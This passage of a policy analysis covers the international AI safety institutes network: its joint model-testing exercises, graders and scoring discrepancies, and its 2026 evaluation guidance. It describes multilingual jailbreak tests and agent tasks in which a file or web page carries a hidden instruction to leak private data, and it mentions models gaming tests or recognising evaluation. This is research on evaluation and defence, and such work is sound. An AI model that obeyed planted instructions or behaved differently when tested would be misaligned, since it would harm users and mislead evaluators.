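Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, launched the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Italy and Germany were potential members at that stage, but in September the US government confirmed Kenya as the last member instead. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November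 2024, with the United States as the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The UK took over as coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members founded the Network with a mission statement rather than a treaty, and the statement describes them as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The Network has no power to inspect a model, demand test results or delay a release. Any access a member has to a company's unreleased models comes from its own country's laws or from an agreement with the company. Members can also decline to take part in a joint exercise.

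| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and data leakage, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Subjects | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, data leakage, hacking |
| Languages in the main language test | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Institutes that ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

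### Three laboratories and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. They published the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes knew that two of their three benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models, but they used them because they wanted to learn how to test together.

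One of the easy benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores still differed by up to 6.5 percentage points.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
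| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes, both of which can deny a model credit for a problem it could solve. One was the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that reasons step by step gives its answer at the end, so a low limit can cut it off before it answers. The other was parsing, in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. A parser can miss a correct answer in a format it was not written to handle.

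In Singapore's first result, the model appeared to get 10.1% of the problems wrong. After debugging, the figure was 3.8%, so about 62% of the apparent mistakes came from the measurement and not from the model. No one could have worked this out from the three original scores alone.

Debugging brought Singapore's result within 0.2 points of the United States' result, but the UK's was still 1.6 points below the US figure. That gap is about twice the combined uncertainty that the two institutes reported, so chance may not explain all of it. One possible cause is that the British team used different worked examples. If a risk threshold had been set at 95%, the UK's result would still have fallen below it and the other two above it.

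The debugging also has two weaknesses as evidence of agreement. The teams looked for errors because their scores differed, so they would probably have missed a mistake that all three had made. They also knew which scores they were trying to reconcile. The institutes later discussed pre-registration, in which testers write down their method before they see any results. That would help with the second weakness, but it would not expose a mistake that all the teams shared.

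SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, produced a wider gap with no bug behind it. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples. Singapore added four examples. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and its score was 9.4 points above the UK's. (The scores are F1 scores, which combine how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.)

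All three numbers are valid, since they describe what the model does with different amounts of help. For catastrophic risk, the highest is usually the most relevant, because a determined attacker will also refine the instructions. But a keeper can specify a token limit in one line, while the effort a team should make is much harder to specify. The institutes dealt with this by reporting the spread of results across several approaches.

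The American institute ran the remaining benchmark, MMMLU, on its own. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the institute gave the model examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may explain part of the gap.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

In the February 2025 exercise, the members tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The test set had 699 prompts, made up of 251 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts, using human and machine translation with checks by native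 speakers, though some languages got only part of the set.

Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B on the prompts in all ten languages. A third model graded the responses, and people from the institutes then graded them by hand. The human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptability rates in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. The models did worst on jailbreak prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of these. On privacy prompts, however, the rate in English was lower than in several other languages. The institutes named the two models but did not disclose which results belonged to which, so the results cannot be used to choose between them.

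The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages the rate was 5% or less. Disagreements arose most often when a response opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The response included legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted it because of the warning, while the human grader thought the detail amounted to encouragement.

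In Japanese, then, the choice of grader could shift a score by more than the gap between English and the weakest language. The human grades are imperfect too. Most languages had few graders, and a different institute usually handled each one, so a strict team could make a model look less safe in the language it graded. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, but up to a fifth may come from the graders.

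Translation can also change what a prompt tests, even when it preserves the meaning of the words. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses with Cantonese-speaking immigrants in Canada in mind, and some of the intellectual property prompts no longer made sense in that context. One was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016. Helping someone copy the poem is legal there, so the prompt no longer described a harm.

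The UK led a separate set of hacking tests, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Mistral Large attempted each of the 40 tasks in the Cybench benchmark ten times in English and ten times in Korean. It also answered 13,000 prompts from a French government benchmark ten times each. This time the members agreed on prompts and settings beforehand and used one software framework, which they say shortened the review. The summary gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how much closer together this preparation brought their results.

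### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

In July 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), they released the results alongside a Network meeting in Vancouver. Singapore led the tests on fraud and data leakage, and the UK again led those on hacking.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore-led tests. The agents were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as a file reader and a payment system. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, like a fake passport. In others the user's request is innocent, but a file or web page the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest are innocent requests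 that an agent could easily mishandle, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one of them includes a password. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones on fraud.

Model A, a larger model with closed weights, passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. Each result comes from a single run. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, sampling error alone is about plus or minus 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be noise.

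A pass also means something different in each type of task. An agent passes a harmful request by refusing it, and an innocent one by carrying it out safely or asking for missing details. On data-leakage tasks in English, Model A passed 34% of the harmful requests and 84% of the tasks with hidden instructions. An equal mix of the two would give an overall score of 59%, while three harmful requests for every task with hidden instructions would give about 47%. Because the overall score depends so much on the mix, these results support the French institute's recommendation to report the types of task separately.

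A model can even seem safe because it is incompetent. Model B did better in Farsi than in English on innocent requests, including those with hidden instructions. Canada's institute, which handled Farsi, had seen many more failed tool calls in that language and suspected that the model was just worse at following malicious instructions in it. If so, the model will become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves. A method for tracking risk over time would have to measure ability and caution separately.

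Two models graded the agents' work, and both disagreed with people more often than the grader in February had. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the average disagreement was about 23% for one grader and 28% for the other. Across languages, disagreement ranged from 15% to 36% for the first grader and from 23% to 41% for the second. The highest rates were mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

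How far an automated grader moves the overall score depends on the direction of its disagreements with people as well as their rate. Suppose people pass 35 of 100 responses, roughly the average here, and an automated grader disagrees on 23. It would pass 58 if it were more lenient every time, and 12 if it were stricter every time. The automated graders were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. An international body that relied on one automated grader for all languages would therefore score models too high in some languages and too low in others.

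The French institute found one avoidable source of error. Graders first had to decide whether a task was harmful, although the testers already knew. They classified one task as harmless even though it required the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. The institute wrote an alternative prompt that doesn't ask graders to make this judgment.

Even within the same report, the Canadian chapter gives Model A's English pass rate as 57.1% and the French chapter gives 60%. The difference might be due to how responses that nobody could classify were treated. Eighty-nine passes out of 156 tasks is 57.1%, and leaving out eight unclassifiable responses would raise that to 60.1%.

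### How settings changed the hacking scores

In the July 2025 hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on the 79 easier tasks of the InterCode benchmark. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time. With the plain prompt used as the baseline for the prompt tests, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode and Model F in 56.5%. On Cybench, both succeeded in about 10% or less.

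Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode, Model E's average score fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. This is probably because Model F had additional settings that Model E lacked, which restricted it to the 64 most likely next tokens and to those that together made up 95% of the probability. Requiring every developer to test at temperature 1.0 would therefore not make their tests equally random.

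Three separate analyses in the body of the report point to Model E as the one that deteriorates. Seah and colleagues swap the models in their closing recommendations and name Model F instead, which would mislead a tester who read only that section. UK AISI's summary has the same mistake.

To see how much the token budget mattered, the institutes recalculated the scores as if they had set lower limits, counting a success only if the agent had used fewer tokens than the limit. Gains levelled off before a million tokens, and doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million added almost nothing. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself rather than making progress. The institutes warn that a stronger model might make good use of the extra tokens, so a limit that suited these models could understate the ability of a newer one.

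Ten attempts per task reduced the uncertainty only slightly more than five did. However, Model E had both successes and failures on 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks, and Model F on 45, so whether one success in ten counts as a solution would matter as much here as it did for developers A and B.

Faults in the test environment also affected the results. One InterCode prompt referred the agent to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures on InterCode and 13% of Model E's. If all those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, Model F would have scored about 74% and Model E about 72%, reversing their order. These scores are upper limits, because the tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a better model would probably have found. Still, the 11-point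 gap between the models could partly reflect how each coped with a faulty test.

Some changes made little difference. Neither of two alternative prompts significantly affected success, and when the institutes removed one of the agents' main tools, the agents usually managed without it. South Korea's institute also varied the temperature in the fraud and leakage tests, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and saw no significant change in how safely Model A behaved. A keeper could use results like these to decide which settings it must fix and which it can leave to the tester, although four or five models are too few to be sure.

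### Two kinds of comparability

The exercises bear on two easily confused questions. The first, comparability between laboratories, is whether different laboratories get the same result when they test the same model. The second, comparability of meaning, is whether a score means the same thing for every model and in every country. Two laboratories could agree that a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in both French and Telugu, but the French and Telugu figures would not be equivalent if the Telugu translations were garbled and the model had failed to understand them.

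Only the November 2024 exercise directly measured how comparable laboratories' results were, using three laboratories and two benchmarks. In February 2025, Japan and Australia reran the harmful requests in one language each to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. In July, three institutes ran the hacking tests, but they divided the settings among themselves and presented the results by model and setting, not by institute. The members have therefore not repeated the 2024 comparison to see whether agreeing on a method in advance removes the differences.

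The institutes reduced differences between laboratories mainly by giving most of the work to one institute. Singapore ran the main language tests in both 2025 exercises on its own platform. This is a sensible way to run an exercise, but a shared risk method has to work for dozens of developers and institutes that follow written instructions on their own equipment, and the 2025 exercises provide little evidence on whether one would.

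The two 2025 exercises mostly uncovered obstacles to making scores comparable in meaning, such as expired copyrights, simulated tools with untranslated parts, and graders that are stricter in some languages than in others. Finding these obstacles was useful, and would have been hard without native speakers in several governments. None of the exercises tested whether a score corresponds to the same amount of real-world danger in two different models, which a risk threshold requires. The members acknowledged this, describing the exercises as research on testing methods and warning readers not to treat the February results as a judgement on whether any system was fit for release.

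### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records what each institute did in each exercise, based on the published reports. Singapore and the UK led parts of all three exercises and ran models in each. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of them. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks, but Singapore's institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Kiswahili was also among the languages in which automated grading was least reliable.

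Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give an institute authority over it. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the evaluation. They acknowledge that reports may leave out work that a member did, and that members may have chosen their roles. Wealth does not fully explain the differences in roles, because Canada is rich and its role was close to Kenya's. An institute that cannot rerun a shared method's tests cannot check the keeper's results, so it has to accept them on trust or reject them.

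Within eight months, the United States went from helping to lead the joint testing to not taking part. A presentation by Korea AISI lists it with the UK, Singapore and Japan as the countries leading the testing in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, omits it from the participants for February 2025, as do Vij and colleagues. This is slightly misleading, because the Network's summary credits the United States with input on the hacking tests. For July 2025, neither the full report nor the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) includes it. Japan AISI's notice of the reports refers to ten countries, but the reports name only nine participants.

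None of these accounts explains the absence, and Adan and colleagues also record it without giving a reason. The hacking tests nevertheless used a version of Cybench that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had created and made public. The United States also remained in the Network. UK AISI (2026) still counts it among the ten members, and CAISI (2026) reports that it hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025 and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in their discussions.

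The absence left the exercise without the team that had got the most out of the model in November 2024, and without the government of the country where most frontier developers are based. The other nine members went ahead. Members can choose which parts to join, so joint testing is more like the optional tiers described earlier than a text that each government can block. The least-ambitious-member problem may still have influenced the choice of subjects, but the reports contain little about how the members negotiated them.

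### Missing models and missing risks

All the models the members have named are open-weight, as were both models in the July 2025 hacking tests. Every institute can therefore run an identical copy without asking permission. A company can change a closed model while keeping its name, and may give some institutes more access than others. But the companies whose risk claims most need comparing mostly sell closed models. The institutes did not identify the only closed model that took part as an agent, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

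The exercises also covered subjects such as fraud, privacy and copyright, which are not the harms for which developers write frontier safety frameworks. No exercise tested whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or whether it could escape its developer's control. The hacking tasks came closest to these harms, and on the harder set both models failed about nine times out of ten. There are good reasons to begin with harmless material, since ten governments cannot easily share questions about pathogens, but it means that the members have practised joint testing where secrecy matters least.

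The members also sometimes publish different versions of the same document. The copy of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' February 2025 summary on Singapore's website lists chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where robust testing matters most. The copy on the Japanese institute's website mentions only cybersecurity in that sentence. The two copies also credit different members with analysing the hacking results. Such differences are harmless in a summary of an experiment, but two official versions of a shared method would cause disputes.

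Adan and colleagues looked for later exercises in October 2026 and found none. The closest thing to a successor is a project by Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), which tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work when nobody is attacking them. The two institutes had noticed this weakness in July 2025. Two institutes can start a project like this without waiting for the other eight, but it does not replace an exercise for the whole Network. Nearly 17 months have passed since the July 2025 results, a little longer than the OECD took to replace its questionnaire, so the findings on token budgets and tool use in particular may no longer hold for current models.

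## The network's written guidance on testing AI models

In 2026 the Network's members moved from testing models together to writing guidance on how to test them, which is closer to the work of keeping a shared method. By then they had renamed the Network and narrowed its aims.

### From safety to measurement

The members confirmed the changes in early December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, held alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. "Measurement, evaluation and science" replaced "safety institutes" in the network's name, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, quote a draft document that calls the change a "re-focus". The head of South Korea's institute also pointed to rapid advances in AI,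 according to MLex's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*.

The members more likely dropped the word "safety" because of politics than because of rapid advances, which could explain only a greater interest in measurement. The American and British institutes had already removed the word from their own names, the British one in February 2025 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*). A few weeks before the San Diego meeting, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argued that the UK had turned away from AI safety to align itself with new American priorities. It cited, among other evidence, both governments' refusal to sign the statement of the 2025 Paris summit. The article criticises British policy, not the Network, but the Network's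 new name fits the same pattern.

The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence as CAISI's reasons for taking part, and includes a promise to "advocate for U.S. interests". Other members presumably pursue their national interests too, so the promise is not evidence that the United States weakened the common text. But it makes the Network harder to present as a neutral keeper of shared methods, especially to countries outside it.

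The Network has changed its aims as well as its name, and the change of aims matters more. When the Network began in November 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, listed four priorities for it, including finding common approaches to interpreting test results. The guidance its members finished in July 2026 does not cover interpretation. It uses the word "safety" only in the names of organisations and the titles of other documents.

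### The February 2026 consensus

On 13 February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains. Evaluators should state what a test is for before they run it, and decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should consider different languages and cultures, check their results for faults, and support any claim about the real world with reasons and estimates of uncertainty. Their reports should describe each test separately, give enough detail for others to repeat the work, and present the main findings in terms non-specialists understand.

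Few people who test models would object to any of this, so the five questions that the members left open are more informative. One is whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing a test measures could lead to real harm. The members had agreed that every test needs a purpose, but not that the purpose has to involve a harm. Some participants noted that evaluators do not always set out to measure risk, which is fair if the client is a company choosing a chatbot. But a method for estimating catastrophic risk starts by describing the harm. A score on virology questions is hard to use until someone explains how a person would get from correct answers to a weapon.

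The other open questions were what evaluators should prioritise, what they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

### The July 2026 document, step by step

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The 20-page text is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models on behalf of governments or businesses. It covers automated tests, in which software (often another model) marks the answers.

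Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help criminals find weaknesses in software. The evaluator first states that purpose and defines the ability to measure, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "Finding memory errors in short programs" is a better definition than "hacking" because it is specific enough to limit what anyone can claim from the score. If the task also requires a different skill, such as writing a clear report, the evaluator should measure that skill separately.

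The next step is to choose and validate existing tests. The Network advises reading the questions where possible and recording whether a test measures the ability directly, measures something related to it, or only predicts it. The test must have enough varied questions and be neither too easy nor too hard. It must also be free of contamination, which happens when a model's training data included the questions, so the model can score well from memory.

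The evaluator then designs the protocol, which sets out the questions, the wording of the prompts, how to run the model and how to score its answers. If a model scores the answers, people should score a representative sample too. The joint exercises had shown how often automated graders disagree with people.

The guidance covers elicitation in the most detail. Evaluators record every change to the prompts and settings, why they made it, and what effect it had. The settings include the randomness of the model's output, how long it reasons, and whether its safeguards are on. The choice of hosting company can also affect results, because some hosts run a compressed copy of a model that performs worse than the original.

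After writing and numbering the test code, the evaluator does small runs before the full test and keeps complete logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions. The evaluator keeps debugging throughout, reading transcripts, especially of failures, and looking for cheating (such as finding the answers online) and for signs that the model has recognised it is being tested.

To find out whether a host is running a degraded copy of a model, the network's guidance advises evaluators to check on a handful of questions that their results roughly match the developer's published score. This check is weak because so few questions can reveal only large faults. With four questions, for example, the only possible scores are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The check also gives an independent evaluator a target score to match, as the teams had when they debugged their results in November 2024.

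### Fixed scoring and flexible prompts

The Network advises evaluators always to use the same criteria and graders for every model, because otherwise a difference between two scores may come from the grading. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings that produce the answers depends on the purpose of the test. Finding out which model responds better to a particular prompt requires giving both models that prompt, but finding out what each model is capable of may require different prompts, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability.

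This distinction is sensible and classifies the disagreements of November 2024 quite well. The parsing errors were scoring faults, which an evaluator should fix. The gap between the American and British scores on the reading test came from generation. If both teams were trying to find the model's best performance, both could have followed the July 2026 guidance and still reported those scores. A reader could see from their records why the scores differed but could not convert one score into the other.

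A keeper could reduce this problem by requiring the same effort for every model, such as 20 revisions of the prompt or a certain number of days' work, but the Network sets no such minimum.

The guidance also leaves the number of attempts to the evaluator. Developer A, which allowed one attempt, and Developer B, which allowed five, would both comply if they explained their choices. The guidance describes comparability as comparison between models, versions or points in time, which a single evaluator can achieve by being consistent. UK AISI expects the agreement to improve comparability between evaluations as well. This is plausible because common records make differences easier to trace, but the members have not published a trial in which several institutes follow the document and compare their scores.

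### Splitting a 200-item test

The guidance is most specific about which questions to use for elicitation. Evaluators should divide a test into three non-overlapping sets: an exploratory set of two to five items for trying things by hand, a tuning set of 70–80% of the items for improving prompts and settings, and an evaluation set of 20–30% used only for the final score. A 200-item test could have 4 exploratory items, 146 for tuning (73%) and 50 for the final score (25%).

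The split is needed because some prompts do well by luck. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any item correctly, whichever of 20 prompts the evaluator uses. The prompts' scores on 200 items will still vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the true 60%. An evaluator who picks the best prompt and reports its score on the same items will therefore report about 66.5% on average, even though that prompt is no better than the others. If a risk threshold were set at 65%, the best score would cross it about three times in four.

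With the split, the evaluator picks the best prompt on the 146 tuning items, where it appears to score about 67.6%. Its average falls back to 60% on the 50 new items because the apparent gain was luck. If a prompt really helps the model, the improvement also shows up on the new items, and therefore in the reported score.

The disadvantage is a less precise result. With 50 items, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 points, compared with ±7 points for 200, and a model with a true score of 60% would exceed a 65% threshold about 24% of the time. The guidance partly addresses this in a footnote, which describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. If an evaluator used about 200 items of a 2,000-item test for tuning, the other 1,800 would give a margin of about ±2 points.

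Tests of dangerous abilities are seldom that large, because experts have to write the tasks and attempt them. A set of 50 long tasks would leave only 10 to 15 for the reported result. With 12 tasks, the margin of error in this example is about 28 percentage points. Running each task several times helps, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks. A body that maintains tests for catastrophic risk would probably need a different rule, such as tuning on tasks of the same kind that need less expert work and saving all the tasks that need the most for the final score.

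### What the document leaves out

The document excludes safeguard red-teaming, tests of agents and assessments that need expert judgement. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. It does not cover open-world evaluations, an emerging way of testing models on less controlled tasks, nor does it cover building new tests or interpreting results. The Australian summary, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), repeats these exclusions.

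| Part of a risk method | What the July 2026 document covers |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm | A stated purpose, which need not involve a harm |
| Test | Choosing existing automated tests, but not writing new ones or testing agents |
| Elicitation | Detailed advice |
| Scoring | Detailed advice, with no fixed number of attempts |
| Threshold | Nothing |
| Overall judgement | Nothing |

To estimate the risk of a biological weapon, an evaluator following the guidance could measure how many virology questions a model answers correctly, but only an uplift study would show whether those answers help a novice more than an internet search does. Experts would have to judge whether the model's instructions would work, and red-teamers would have to test whether its safeguards stop people from getting them. For large-scale hacking, the relevant systems are agents. Whether a model escapes its developer's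 control depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do, so estimating that risk would also require propensity tests.

Question-and-answer tests are still useful for ruling out dangers. If a model does badly on basic virology despite careful elicitation, it is unlikely to be much help with a biological weapon. But a good score does not establish that it would help, and the best current models do well on many such tests. The Network warns evaluators of frontier models to watch for tests that have become too easy, but it does not cover how to write harder ones.

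Individual members have published papers that fill some of the gaps. For agents, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing with realistic tools in a sealed-off environment, giving credit for partly completed tasks, and checking whether the agent did what it claims. For thresholds, it suggests listing unacceptable failures and comparing the system with its earlier versions, similar systems or people.

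Comparing a system with its earlier versions is risky when the possible harm is catastrophic. If each version is allowed to be up to 5% more dangerous than the last, ten updates can leave a system 63% more dangerous than the original, even though every version passed the comparison. Singapore's examples mostly concern ordinary business uses, where mistakes are easier to correct, such as a customer-service chatbot inventing a refund policy. The institute also lists comparing results from different systems as an unsolved problem.

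*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's ISED, proposes reporting a confidence interval with almost every result. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better. The paper also suggests that evaluators withhold dangerous details from the public but share some of them with trusted bodies, and that the Network's members could keep part of a test secret so that developers cannot train on it. Looking after secret tests would be a useful job for an international body, and governments are better placed to do it than most private groups.

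According to UK AISI, the French institute's advice on priorities is to first work out which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a paper that the EU's AI Office co-wrote on how much testing is enough. The Network could adopt ideas from these papers later, but the papers don't commit the other members to anything.

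### The American draft behind the text

The Network based its document on a national one. CAISI released the first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network's consensus. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft practice by practice, so it can be compared with the Network's document in some detail.

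| | NIST draft, January 2026 | Network document, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and choice of tests | Included | Included |
| Protocol, running and debugging | Included | Included |
| Elicitation | One of several design principles | A separate section, with the three-way split |
| Agents | Included | Left out |
| Analysis | Statistical methods and sources of uncertainty | Brief advice on averages and uncertainty |
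| Reporting | Sharing data and transcripts, qualifying claims | Records to keep, but no section on reporting |

The members kept the first two parts of the American draft largely intact and left out most of the third. They added advice for third-party evaluators, and their three-way split follows a protocol from the British institute. Within its narrower scope, the common text looks at least as demanding as the draft. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a separate NIST publication on statistical models that goes further on analysis.

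The members also kept one of the draft's weaknesses by recommending repeated runs but letting evaluators balance the number against their budget. Princeton's researchers had urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of a trade-off between cost and precision. After testing 14 frontier models in more than 500 runs, they found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Repeated runs help show whether an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks fails on the same 30% every time, which its owner can plan for, or on different tasks in each run, which is harder to manage.

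Building on the American draft saved time but gave the United States much of the influence that comes with setting an agenda. NIST notes that the February consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. The July document refers readers to that draft for more detail at almost every step. When NIST issues a final version, the members will have to either leave those references pointing to an outdated text or adopt changes that one government made.

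### A reluctant member or a first step

The gaps in the document could reflect the least-ambitious-member problem. The members had material on agents to work with, because they had finished joint tests of agents a year earlier and the American draft already covered them. Singapore published on agents and thresholds in the same month that the Network left both out. The members also omitted what a score means and when it is too high, which are the matters most likely to constrain a government or a company.

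However, starting with automated tests makes practical sense. The Network expects them to be among the first tests that new evaluators run, and it may cover other kinds in later publications. Agents are also harder to test. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a paper reporting on a workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say that many existing practices suit agents poorly.

A veto is also an unlikely explanation for some of the omissions, because every member had agreed in February that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, describe each test separately and write findings that non-specialists can follow. The July document contains no advice on these points and mentions differences in language only in its opening sentence. The members more likely followed the structure of the first two parts of the American draft and stopped there.

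It therefore seems more likely that the network left agents for later, and UK AISI promises that the next round of guidance will give them particular attention. That explanation is less convincing for interpretation, which was a priority in 2024 but does not appear in the same announcement. The document is an easy test of consensus because governments have little reason to block voluntary advice to evaluators. Agreeing on a common threshold for dangerous hacking ability would be much harder.

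### Twenty months to the first document

The members first met in November 2024 and completed the document 20 months later. At the latest pace estimated by METR, AI time horizons would have doubled 5.6 times in that period, a 47-fold increase. At the 2019–2025 pace, they would have doubled 3.2 times, a roughly ninefold increase. The members worked faster once they had a draft to build on, finishing the text about seven and a half months after the San Diego meeting. At the latest pace, that is enough time for about two doublings.

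The advice to keep logs, or to separate the test items used for tuning from those used for reported results, will not go out of date quickly. But the document leaves out agents, and the time-horizon figures measure growth in what agents can do. The document also has no version number or schedule for revision, although the Network advises evaluators to number the versions of their tests.

By early December 2026 the members do not appear to have published the promised guidance on agents. Only four and a half months had passed since the July document, so this is not yet evidence that they cannot agree. If the second document takes as long as the first did after San Diego, it will appear in March 2027. Until then, the July document refers anyone testing an agent to several other sources, including the American draft and a protocol from METR. Evaluators must decide which to follow where those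 sources differ.

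## The International AI Safety Report

The Network's guidance leaves out what a score means and when it is too high. The International AI Safety Report covers both. Governments requested the Report and comment on drafts, but independent researchers decide the wording and do not need governments to agree. However, the Report reviews published evidence rather than maintaining a shared method.

### Who writes it and who can object

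At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver a report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio, as Chair, chose the writers and had the final say on the scope and wording.

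Each country at the summit could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, as could the UN and, later, the EU and the OECD. The panel had to meet at least twice for each version to comment on drafts. If its members disagreed, Bengio and the secretariat first looked for a consensus. If they found none, Bengio decided, and a member who still objected could have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

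The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) was produced in much the same way. A team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the content, and the panel gave "technical feedback only". Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, about 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and a group of senior researchers. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

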